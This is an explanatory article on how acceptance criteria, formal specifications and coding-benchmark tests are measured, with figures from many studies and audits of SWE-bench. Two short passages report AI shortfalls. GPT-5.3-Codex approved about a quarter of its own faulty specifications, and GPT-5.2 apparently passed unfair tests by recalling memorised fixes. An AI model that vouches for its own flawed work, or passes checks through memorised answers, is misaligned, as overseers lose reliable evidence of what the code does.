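Suppose some people on the charity's list have two addresses, and the charity wants to estimate how many people the list contains. No program can work out the exact number from the addresses, so any estimate close to the true number is acceptable.

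A criterion can allow this tolerance without being vague if it states the limits. INCOSE's guide recommends defining each quantity with a range of values. "Within 5% of the true number" is as definite as "no address occurs twice", whereas "roughly right" would be vague and requiring the exact number would be excess detail. A badly chosen range is an error that causes false rejections if it is too narrow and false acceptances if it is too wide.

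A further problem arises if the estimate can't be within 5% every time. The charity might require it to be that close on at least 95% of lists. A tester can invent 20 lists of people, so that the true numbers are known, and pass the program if at least 19 estimates are close enough. If the lists are independent, a program that meets the requirement exactly, with a 95% chance of success on each list, passes with probability

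0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.74

The test therefore rejects an acceptable program about one time in four. A program that succeeds on only 85% of lists passes about 18% of the time. These wrong verdicts come from the small sample, not the criterion, and testing more lists would make them rarer.

### Requirements smells

Naumcheva and colleagues argue that the only way to avoid ambiguity is to introduce some formality, but they cite a survey in which only 6% of projects used formal notations. Most criteria are written in ordinary language, so a quick automatic check of the wording would be useful.

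Femmer and colleagues borrowed the term "smell" from programming, where it means a visible symptom of possibly bad code. A requirements smell indicates a quality problem at a specific place in the text and can be detected by a specific method, but it doesn't prove that there is a defect. They took their smells from the language criteria in the 2011 edition of standard 29148. These include subjective words, loopholes ("as far as possible"), open-ended terms ("sufficient"), superlatives, comparatives, negative statements and unclear pronouns. Their tool, Smella, finds smells using dictionaries and grammatical analysis.

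They tried the tool, which works like a spelling checker, on documents from three companies and a university course. On average, 59% of the passages it flagged were real smells, and it found 82% of the smells present, though both figures varied widely between smells. The 82% figure comes from only four documents. At one of the companies, practitioners reviewed 20 findings. They considered 65% relevant, would have acted on 50%, and had been unaware of 45%.

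Most of these smells indicate vagueness. Unclear pronouns indicate ambiguity, and a negative statement can indicate incompleteness, because it may rule out a behaviour without specifying what the system should do instead. None of the smells indicates contradiction, excess detail or error. Femmer and colleagues think missing or incorrect information about the domain cannot be detected unless someone first formalises the domain's concepts. "Remove duplicate entries from the mailing list" contains no suspicious words, yet it leaves five points open.

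### INVEST and AI raters

Many teams write requirements as user stories, short descriptions on the pattern "As a [role], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". INVEST is a checklist of six qualities that a user story should have. A language model can apply such a checklist without a list of suspicious words. *DeepQuali* (Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely a model's ratings match people's ratings.

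Two small German software companies each supplied five user stories and two experts, who rated the stories from 1 to 4 on every INVEST quality and on readiness for implementation. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rated the same stories. Each row of the table shows how often the model's rating exactly matched an expert's, out of 20 comparisons.

| Quality | Meaning | Exact matches out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
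| Independent | The team can implement it without waiting for other stories | 9 |
| Negotiable | Its details are open to discussion | 7 |
| Valuable | It benefits the user or customer | 13 |
| Estimable | The team can estimate the effort | 8 |
| Small | It fits into one short round of work | 7 |
| Testable | Its acceptance criteria are clear, and the team can test it | 3 |
| Ready to implement | Overall judgment, not part of INVEST | 10 |

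The model matched the experts in 47 of the 120 INVEST comparisons, or 39%. It did worst on testability, the quality most closely related to acceptance criteria. Random ratings would match in about 5 of 20 comparisons, or 25%.

Exact match is a strict measure because it counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete miss. The comparison was also uneven because the experts rated three explicit statements for each INVEST quality, while the model had to supply its own definitions. The experts' ratings were not a firm standard either. Trendowicz and colleagues measured how similarly the two experts at each company ranked the stories, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.36 at one company and 0.46 at the other. With ten stories and four experts, these figures are weak evidence about other teams or newer models.

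The experts were more favourable when they saw the model's ratings with its explanations, and Trendowicz and colleagues report that they largely agreed with the assessments. They found the explanations helpful, but some felt that the model "searches" for problems even where there are none. On testability, however, the experts at both companies tended to give lower ratings than the model. A team that relied on such ratings to decide which stories were ready for a coding agent could let through stories whose criteria its own engineers considered hard to test.

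The "Negotiable" criterion in INVEST also depends on developers and customers discussing the details before anyone writes code. A coding agent may never have that discussion. If it starts work directly from the story, it has to settle every detail left open for negotiation by itself.

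## Measuring the quality of a specification

Teams can use checklists such as INVEST to judge the wording of a criterion. If the criterion is precise enough for a computer to evaluate, they can also test it on correct and incorrect results to see which ones it accepts.

Measuring a specification's quality is hard because it requires knowing which results are right, and Lahiri argues that only the user can decide that. Every automatic measure therefore relies on a substitute for the user, such as a set of examples, a reference program or another specification, and its score is only as good as that substitute.

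### Soundness and completeness on a set of examples

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, uses examples, each of which pairs an input with a correct output. The procedure has four steps:

1. Check that the specification accepts every pair. If it does, it is sound with respect to these examples.
2. Alter the outputs and leave the inputs alone. Lahiri's tool makes up to five alterations per example. It flips true to false, adds or subtracts a random number from 1 to 10, changes or appends a character, or drops or inserts a list element.
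3. Count how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects. Completeness is this number divided by the number of altered pairs.
4. Average the scores over the examples.

None of this requires an implementation, so a team can do it before anyone writes the code.

Lahiri's main example is a task to find the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 had written a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The specification requires that every element of the result is in both lists and that no element occurs twice. The researchers who compiled the dataset had reviewed this specification by hand and labelled it strong.

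For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the expected output is [4,5]. The table shows how the specification treats this output and five altered versions of it. Lahiri reports the results for [4] and [5], and the three insertions are invented.

| Output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [4] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [5] | Accepts | Rejects |
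| [4,5,8] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [7,4,5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,9,5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| Soundness | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Completeness | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1 |

The score of 0.6 matches the one Lahiri reports. The first condition is too weak because it requires every number in the result to be in both lists, but doesn't require every number the lists share to be in the result. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification. The corrected condition requires a number to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

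The empty list isn't among the five alterations, because the tool drops only one element at a time. Adding it would lower the first score to 3/6, or 0.5. A completeness score therefore depends on which alterations the tool makes, so scores from different tools are not comparable.

A specification can also score perfectly on both measures and still be wrong. The dataset has three examples for this task, and the expected outputs, [4,5], [3,4] and [13,14], are all in ascending order. A specification that also required ascending order would pass every check, even though Lahiri accepts [5,4] as well. One correct output per input may not reveal this excess detail. Too much leniency can also go unnoticed. For example, Lahiri's two conditions for dropping every repeated number accept [1,1,3,4], but a random insertion may never produce that list.

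Lahiri considers a stricter check, which a specification passes only if it rules out every output except the expected one. This resembles Djinnlang's rule that only one output may satisfy a specification. He rejects the check because it gives no credit to a useful but partial specification and fails a correct specification that allows both [4,5] and [5,4].

Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, specifications that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. One exception was a specification for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so any sufficiently large number would satisfy it.

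Some specifications labelled strong failed the soundness check because the examples were wrong. In one, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. But in the duplicate-removal task, the examples exposed a misreading by GPT-4. It had specified keeping one copy of each number, while the examples called for removing every number that appeared more than once. The check caught this because the examples came from the original dataset, not from GPT-4.

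### Wrong answers from programming contests

In his later article, Lahiri notes that the altered outputs should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) found such mistakes on Codeforces, a programming contest site where participants can "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input that breaks it. The rival program's output on that input is a wrong answer from a real attempt at the problem.

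The benchmark contains 581 tasks. In each, a model turns a Codeforces contest problem into a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. The specification must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, and, for valid inputs, accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. It passes only if it does so on every test. Because Codeforces has its own program for judging outputs, the tests can include correct answers that differ from the official one.

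Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" as Barr and colleagues do, and so does *AuXSpec* (2026). Their soundness corresponds to Lahiri's completeness, so a "sound but incomplete" specification can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the source.

Testing the specifications against invalid inputs and wrong outputs exposed failures that correct examples alone would have missed. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid input and correct output in 76.6% of tasks, but only 57.8% of its specifications also rejected every invalid input and wrong output. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, the share fell from 82.4% to 77.8%.

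Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks that had a single correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty Verus specification. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. Python is much more common than Verus, though, so unfamiliar notation may explain part of the difference.

GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own specifications. It approved 49 (about 26%) of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test. An AI reviewer's approval is therefore weaker evidence than testing the specification on concrete cases, at least when the reviewer also wrote the specification.

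### Mutation testing

Mutation testing introduces deliberate errors into code. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small change, such as < replaced by ≤. A test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants it kills.

Suppose the charity has a program that keeps the first copy of each address, ignores letter case, preserves the list's order and leaves blank rows unchanged. Its only test is the earlier Given/When/Then example, in which the program removes the last entry from the list Ann@example.org, bob@example.org, ann@example.org.

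| Mutant | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Treats capital and small letters as different | Fails, so the test kills it |
| Keeps the latest copy | Fails, so the test kills it |
| Sorts the result alphabetically | Passes |
| Deletes blank rows | Passes |

The mutation score is 2/4, or 0.5. The two surviving mutants show what the test doesn't check. Each may mean that a test is missing or that the charity left the point open on purpose, and somebody has to ask the office manager which it is. If she doesn't care about the order, a test that killed the sorting mutant would be too strict.

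Suppose the original program implements the ticket incorrectly and removes every copy of any repeated address, and its tests expect this. One possible mutant keeps a single copy of each address, which is what the charity wants. The tests kill this mutant, and the mutation score goes up. Mutation testing shows whether the checks detect changes to the code. It assumes the original code was correct, so it can't show whether the criteria match the intent.

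In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) apply mutation testing to specifications. They score a postcondition, a condition that must hold after a function has run, by the share of faulty programs, or mutants, it rejects. Since a small edit may not resemble a real bug, they have a language model write many implementations from the task description and keep those that differ from a reference program on at least one test. They count a postcondition as correct if the reference program satisfies it on the available tests. GPT-4 could produce correct postconditions for up to 96% of the problems, and these rejected up to 81% of the faulty programs on average.

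The gap between how often specifications accept the right program and how often they reject wrong ones is larger on real projects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) contains 420 functions from 121 open-source projects, with an average of more than 20 mutants each. A set of postconditions counts as complete only if the original function satisfies it and it rejects every mutant. GPT-5 produced complete sets at most 17% of the time in Python and 43% in Java. For most of the five models tested, fewer than half of the sets that accepted the original function were complete.

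Zhang and Zhai call their measure a proxy. They keep only mutants that fail the project's existing tests, which removes harmless changes but also any bug those tests would miss. A set of postconditions can therefore get a perfect score and still miss the same bugs as the test suite. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) compared a mutation-based score with human judgments and concluded that the score was reliable, but the comparison covered only 20 specifications.

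### Reference specifications and failed proofs

Another approach is to compare a generated specification with one written by an expert. *SpecAgent* (2026) uses Frama-C, a verification tool for C, to try to prove that each implies the other. Precision is the share of generated specifications that are correct, and recall is the share of expert specifications that the generated ones match in strength.

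*Path2Spec* (2026) compares a specification's inputs and outputs separately against a reference specification. A good specification should cover at least the same valid inputs as the reference and constrain the output at least as tightly. If it covers more inputs but constrains the output less, neither specification is stronger overall, and the comparison is undecidable.

A proof of equivalence covers every input, which no set of examples can do. However, an expert has to write the reference and may misunderstand the user, and the proofs are difficult. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* attempted such proofs for 29 HumanEval exercises where a human-written and a model-written specification had both passed a test-based evaluation. It proved only 9 pairs equivalent. For 3 more, the prover managed only one direction, but manual inspection showed that the specifications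 were equivalent. The other 17 pairs remained unresolved, since a failed proof can mean either that the specifications differ or that the prover wasn't good enough.

The paper's own method, COINS, avoids most equivalence proofs by testing specifications on individual cases, as Lahiri does. A language model writes the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant. To pass, a specification must provably accept all the correct input/output pairs for an exercise, about 756 on average, and the model must fail to prove that the specification accepts any of 10 wrong pairs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28.05% of its specifications passing.

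Proof difficulty still affects these scores. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs for specifications by human experts, only 30.49% of them passed the correct pairs, although other experts had reviewed them all. To separate the two influences, the researchers started with six models that each checked their own specifications and changed one factor at a time:

| Specifications | Prover | Average share that passed the correct pairs |
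|---|---|---|
| The model's own | The same model | 7.8% |
| Human-written | The same model | 12.9% |
| The model's own | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10.9% |

Better specifications added 5.08 percentage points, and a stronger prover added 3.05. The 3.05-point gain is an average over all six models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which was itself the stronger prover and so could not gain from the replacement. The other five gained about 3.7 points on average. Part of the 5.08-point gain may have come from the human specifications being easier to prove things about. Both factors mattered in this experiment, but their relative size is uncertain.

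For all six models in COINS, every specification that passed the tests with correct pairs also passed the tests with wrong pairs. The researchers attribute this to the thorough tests and the simplicity of the exercises. The method is also lenient, since a specification fails only if the model proves that the specification accepts a wrong pair. Verus-SpecGym can run a specification when a proof attempt is inconclusive, so it depends less on the prover's skill.

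### Generated code as a stand-in for the user

Proofs require a formal specification, which most tickets lack. *WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) instead judges requirements written in structured prose by the code generated from them. The system gathers context from the repository, writes a detailed requirement, and generates both code and tests from it. If the code fails any test, the system classifies the problem as a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity, and revises the requirement.

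The measures catch a misreading under different conditions. For example, a model might misread the charity's ticket and write a specification that requires dropping every repeated address.

| Measure | Ground truth | When it would catch the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Test-based scores (Lahiri, COINS, Verus-SpecGym) | Examples with known results | An example contains a repeated address, and its output keeps one copy |
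| Mutants of a reference program (Endres and colleagues) | The program and its test inputs | The program keeps one copy, and an input contains a repeated address |
| Comparison with a reference specification | The reference specification | Its author knew that the charity wanted one copy |
| WiseSpec's internal score | Tests generated from the same requirement | The code and the tests happen to follow different readings |

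WiseSpec's score is a circular measure of whether a requirement matches the intent, because the code and the tests both inherit any clear mistake in the requirement. The score can still detect a requirement that contradicts itself or is so vague that the code and the tests diverge. A failure can also come from an ordinary bug in the code or the tests, and then the requirement needs no revision.

The final evaluation of WiseSpec uses the benchmarks' own tests, so it is not circular. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks from real repositories, WiseSpec with DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 35%, while the coding agent Claude Code solved 24% with the same model. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 56% and 53%. The system as a whole seems to help, but Tian compares it only with other agents, not with a version without the scoring step, so the gain could come largely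 from the context WiseSpec gathers.

Another way to assess a specification is to give it to several models and measure how often their programs agree, on the assumption that a precise specification leaves less room for differences. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, tested this on 75 pieces of database code that three models converted from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Agreement was 83.1% without a specification and 83.8% with a detailed one. The specification did raise the share of output that loaded without errors from 72.0% to 97.3%. But in a separate check against a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 results were correct with or without it. The models agreed mostly because they shared defaults, so their agreement was little evidence of a good specification or of correct code.

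## What a formal proof does and does not establish

Unlike tests, a formal proof covers every valid input at once, which makes it the strongest form of automated verification.

### What a proof rules out

In Dafny and Verus, a function's contract pairs its postcondition Q with a precondition P, which describes the inputs the function must handle. If the verifier accepts a program C, it has established

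{P} C {Q}

which means that for every input satisfying P, if C finishes, its output satisfies Q.

Lean (2026) describes an AI system that converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant. The new code passed the test suite. The system also proved that compressing any data at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original data, provided that the data fits within the decompressor's size limit. Testing could not show this for every possible file.

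A proof can be useful even if it finds no bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large effort to verify the library found no new memory safety vulnerabilities, which suggests that its existing tests are good. The effort did establish that certain kinds of memory error cannot occur in the verified functions on any input within scope. It also exposed missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation, partly because people have to state requirements exactly when they write a formal specification.

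Formal proofs also have a good track record. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that many orders of magnitude fewer bugs have been found in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, than in ordinary compilers.

### A contract that a trivial program satisfies

All of this depends on what P and Q say. The following Dafny program is based on an example in *Verified but Vacuous*. It is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

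```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For [5,3,7] it returns 0. The proof goes through because `MaxCorrect`, despite its name, requires only that the result is not negative.

Henniger and colleagues' two-line specification of the maximum would rule this program out, but it needs both lines. Returning the first element would satisfy a specification that required only that the result be in the list, and adding up the absolute values of all the elements would satisfy one that required only that no element be greater than the result.

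The theorem about zlib has a similar weakness. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that does the same, satisfies it. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read. Tests can check both on real files, so they remain useful alongside the proof.

### Proofs with little to prove

*Verified but Vacuous* separates three "surfaces" on which verified code can fail, and measures them on AI-generated programs.

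| Surface | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the verifier accept the program? | Yes for 99.1% of HumanEval programs |
| B | Does a postcondition refer to a predicate or function defined in the specification? | Yes for 1.9% of those accepted programs |
| C | Does the specification capture the requirement? | 11.48% and 14.82% of fully verified programs failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks |

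The results for A and B come from a reproduction of an existing pipeline, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing the Dafny code. Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny checked properties such as termination but proved nothing about their results. The share that passed B was about as low on two other Python benchmarks, at 2.7% and 2.3%.

These figures reflect the pipeline more than the model. The example in the pipeline's prompt has no postcondition, and it puts the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the HumanEval programs probably work, since 92.6% passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs add little evidence that they do.

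B is also a crude check. It rejects a good postcondition if the model writes it out in full instead of calling a named predicate, and it accepts `MaxCorrect`.

For C, the researchers used their own pipeline, which requires every program component to pass B. In the table, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed on a Rust version of MBPP, and 229 of 1,545 failed on problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. A weak specification could cause these failures, but so could an error in translating Dafny to Rust or a faulty test.

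Many verified programs passed the hidden tests and appeared correct, even though their specifications would also have allowed incorrect programs. Of 1,316 LeetCode programs that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed a set of checks that covered their preconditions and postconditions.

### Comparing accepted contracts with a reference

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the strength of contracts more directly. Five language models, using four workflows, wrote contracts and proofs for 762 Rust tasks that each had a reference contract. Verus accepted 7,134 of the 13,716 attempts, and 7,081 of those contained the function in question.

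For each generated contract (P, Q) and reference contract (P₀, Q₀), the researchers asked Verus to prove four implications:

- P₀ ⇒ P: the generated contract admits every input that the reference admits.
- Q ⇒ Q₀: it guarantees at least as much about the output.
- P ⇒ P₀: it admits no further inputs.
- Q₀ ⇒ Q: it guarantees nothing more.

If all four hold, the contracts are equivalent. Verus proved equivalence for 46.8% of the accepted attempts that had a score, compared with 14.5% of the attempts whose own proofs had failed. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a good contract.

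One generated contract was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the right length but did not require it to belong to the collection. For the collection {[1,2], [3]}, the contract would allow the answer [9].

Someone who just wants working code may care more about the first two implications than about equivalence. If both hold, any program that meets the generated contract also meets the reference contract. Verus proved both for 69.4% of the accepted attempts.

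Wang and colleagues stress that a missing proof does not show that the contracts differ. A prover can fail to prove a true statement, and the comparison of postconditions also includes inputs that neither contract allows. In one case, a contract for finding the smallest element of an array failed the comparison only because Verus also considered empty arrays. The missing proofs therefore do not establish that more than half of the accepted contracts are faulty.

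The researchers also looked for vacuous contracts and tested each contract on concrete inputs and outputs. Only 42.3% of the accepted attempts passed all the checks, and at least one check flagged 53.5%. Of the flagged attempts, 44.7% (about 24% of all accepted attempts) had a counterexample or a proof that part of the contract was vacuous. Most of the other flags came only from failed proofs.

Acceptance rate was also a poor way to compare workflows. With the model Qwen-Coder, the StarVerus workflow had an acceptance rate 20.6 percentage points higher than VeruSAGE's, but their shares of contracts proved equivalent differed by at most half a percentage point.

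### Errors in the reference specifications

These comparisons assume that the reference is right, but the reference for the smallest-element task was wrong. It didn't require the minimum to be an element of the array. All 11 accepted contracts did, so they all counted as different. After Wang and colleagues added the missing condition, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent. They reviewed 61 references that looked suspicious and found candidate defects in 36. Because those 61 were not a random sample, this is weak evidence about how many of the other 701 are defective.

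In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, a model must write a specification in Lean and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. The auditors ran three AI agents on every problem and asked them to report any bug that made a task impossible.

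The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 entries. CLEVER's developers reviewed the findings one by one and accepted all of them, which makes this much stronger evidence than the agents' opinions alone. Of the 80 references, 48 expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean, most often by writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". In the charity's program, this mistake would turn "if the old list has entries, so does the new one" into "the old list has entries, and so does the new one", which no program can satisfy when the old list is empty. Another 21 references misinterpreted the problem description.

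Models often produced valid proofs even when the specification was wrong. Of the 81 entries with flawed specifications, counting one with a faulty helper definition, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a program and a valid proof for 34, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi K2.5 for 24. They succeeded more often when the flaw made the specification weaker, although that comparison was exploratory.

CLEVER's test of equivalence has a loophole as well. It has the form

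∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

where P and Q are now whole specifications and f is a program. The two sides must be true of the same programs. If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides are always false, and the specifications count as equivalent no matter what they say. Claude proved two such empty equivalences.

In 13 other entries, the reference specification was sound, but the description allowed another defensible reading, and no model-written specification matched the reference. Asking Claude to list several readings of each problem raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65 across the 80 entries with sound specifications.

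### Scoring the specification and the code together

Newer benchmarks require both an adequate specification and a proof that the code meets it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives only a description and a function signature, and must work from its own specification throughout.

People wrote a list of obligations for each problem in advance. An automatic procedure checks whether the model's specification covers them all, and a verifier checks the code against that specification. Joint success means passing both checks on the same problem. The table averages the results for four models over the four languages.

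| Method | Verifier accepts the code | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Write a specification, then a program | 71% | 44% |
| The same, with repairs after failed proofs | 80% | 47% |
| List the constraints before writing the specification | 66% | 46% |
| List the constraints and repair the program | 76% | 49% |

Repairs alone gave the highest acceptance rate, but combining repairs with a list of constraints gave the highest joint success. Repairing a program can't add a requirement that its specification leaves out. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, repairs raised the number of accepted programs from 34 to 60 out of 100, but joint successes rose only from 8 to 11.

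Listing the constraints made specifications more complete but often made programs harder to verify. A team that judged its pipeline by acceptance alone might therefore drop a step that was improving its specifications. Claude Sonnet 5 with both steps had the highest joint success rate, 65.5%.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate on 1,006 harder problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. GPT-5.5, the strongest of ten models, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. When given a correct specification and correct code, it wrote the proof 13.82% of the time. It produced all three for 6.76% of the problems.

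The main obstacle here was the proof. These figures also come from single attempts. On a subset of 200 problems, ten rounds of repair raised GPT-5.5's proof success rate to 48.5%, so the low joint rate is a poor guide to what an agent with a verifier and more time could do.

Experts had reviewed the benchmark's specifications, but Xie and colleagues still found 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs. For example, one task is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Its original postcondition accepted [-9,-8], although a list has no negative positions.

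### Bugs in verified software

The verified version of zlib also had bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs in order to run. A passage quoted on Hacker News describes another bug, in which the program could run out of memory and stop working. This bug occurred because nobody had verified the part that reads archive files.

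Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only data that the program itself has compressed. An archive from a stranger may be malformed, and for someone who opens such files, safe handling of them may matter more than the property that the AI system proved.

The bugs found in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in parts the proof did not cover or in the specification. Most were in the unverified last stage, which prints the assembly instructions. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* describes these bugs as common engineering problems that systematic testing could address.

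Specification errors can be harder to notice. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined C code that Amazon Web Services had already verified. For one hash-table function, the original verification had used a faulty stub (a simplified stand-in for the real code), which hid an error in the specification. Measuring which lines the verification covered did not reliably reveal such errors, so the researchers added a check for postconditions that the program can never reach, since these hold trivially whatever they state.

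Researchers have found similar problems in other projects. *MutDafny* (2025) cites a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) found specification errors in 35 verification harnesses (small programs that set up a check) across ten open-source projects.

A formal proof also depends on the proof checker being correct. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small core that checks every proof. According to the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quoted by skybrian, they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*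 (2026) shows another Lean bug, since patched by the developers, that made a tiny false proof of that theorem appear valid.

Such bugs are a minor worry for most software, and Lean now has several independent kernels, so a team can check the same proof with more than one of them. But if someone translated the `MaxCorrect` example into Lean, every kernel should accept the proof, because 0 is greater than or equal to 0.

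## What audits of coding benchmarks found

Formal proofs are still rare in everyday software, so AI-generated code is usually verified with a test suite. Researchers have looked especially closely at the test suites of SWE-bench and its successors, benchmarks that measure whether coding agents can solve real programming problems.

### Issue texts and hidden tests

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, where users report problems as issues and developers propose changes as pull requests. Each task pairs an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). *UTBoost* (2025), a paper on strengthening the benchmark's tests, counts 2,294 such pairs.

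The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen:

- Evaluation tests fail on the old code and pass after the original fix. Most of them come from the pull request.
- Regression tests pass both before and after the original fix. They check that the rest of the program still works.

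A patch counts as a solution only if it passes all of them.

These tasks are a natural experiment on whether a task's description agrees with its tests. Typically, one person wrote the issue to report a problem and another wrote the tests to confirm a particular fix, perhaps after a long discussion that isn't part of the task. Neither had reason to make sure that a stranger could pass the tests by following the issue. Many agents have since attempted the same tasks, so auditors also have many patches that solve them in different ways.

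In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unsuitable tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) separates two judgments in such a review: whether the description is clear enough to work from, and whether the tests are suitable for judging the result. For example, one issue in Django, a framework for building websites, asks developers to deprecate a feature called `length_is`, which means warning users that it will be removed. The request is clear, but the reviewers judged the tests inadequate because they require one exact wording of the warning. Reviewing a task this way takes about an hour and costs about $100.

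### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by limits in the models or flaws in the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

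The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation. One issue asks for diagrams of Python code to show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer happened to create. A patch without a function of that name fails before the tests can look at its diagrams.
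- In 26 tasks, the tests checked functions that the description never mentions. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task description contains only one of them. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them, and unfair tests would be concentrated among such tasks. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, therefore treat the audit as good evidence of how evaluations go wrong, but not of how often. If the engineers were right, the audit does give a lower bound for the whole benchmark. At least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, would be faulty even if the 362 tasks outside the audit were all flawless.

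A model can still pass an unfair test if it memorized the original fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Passing such a test is as much evidence of exposure to the answer as of programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

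### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) took precautions against these faults when they built *SWE-Bench Pro*, which has 731 public tasks. They added written requirements to each task description and, where relevant, the names that the tests expected. Human reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes how OpenAI first used an automated filter to compare the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%). In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged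 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

| Fault | What is wrong | Usual wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |
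| Misleading prompt | The prompt points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |

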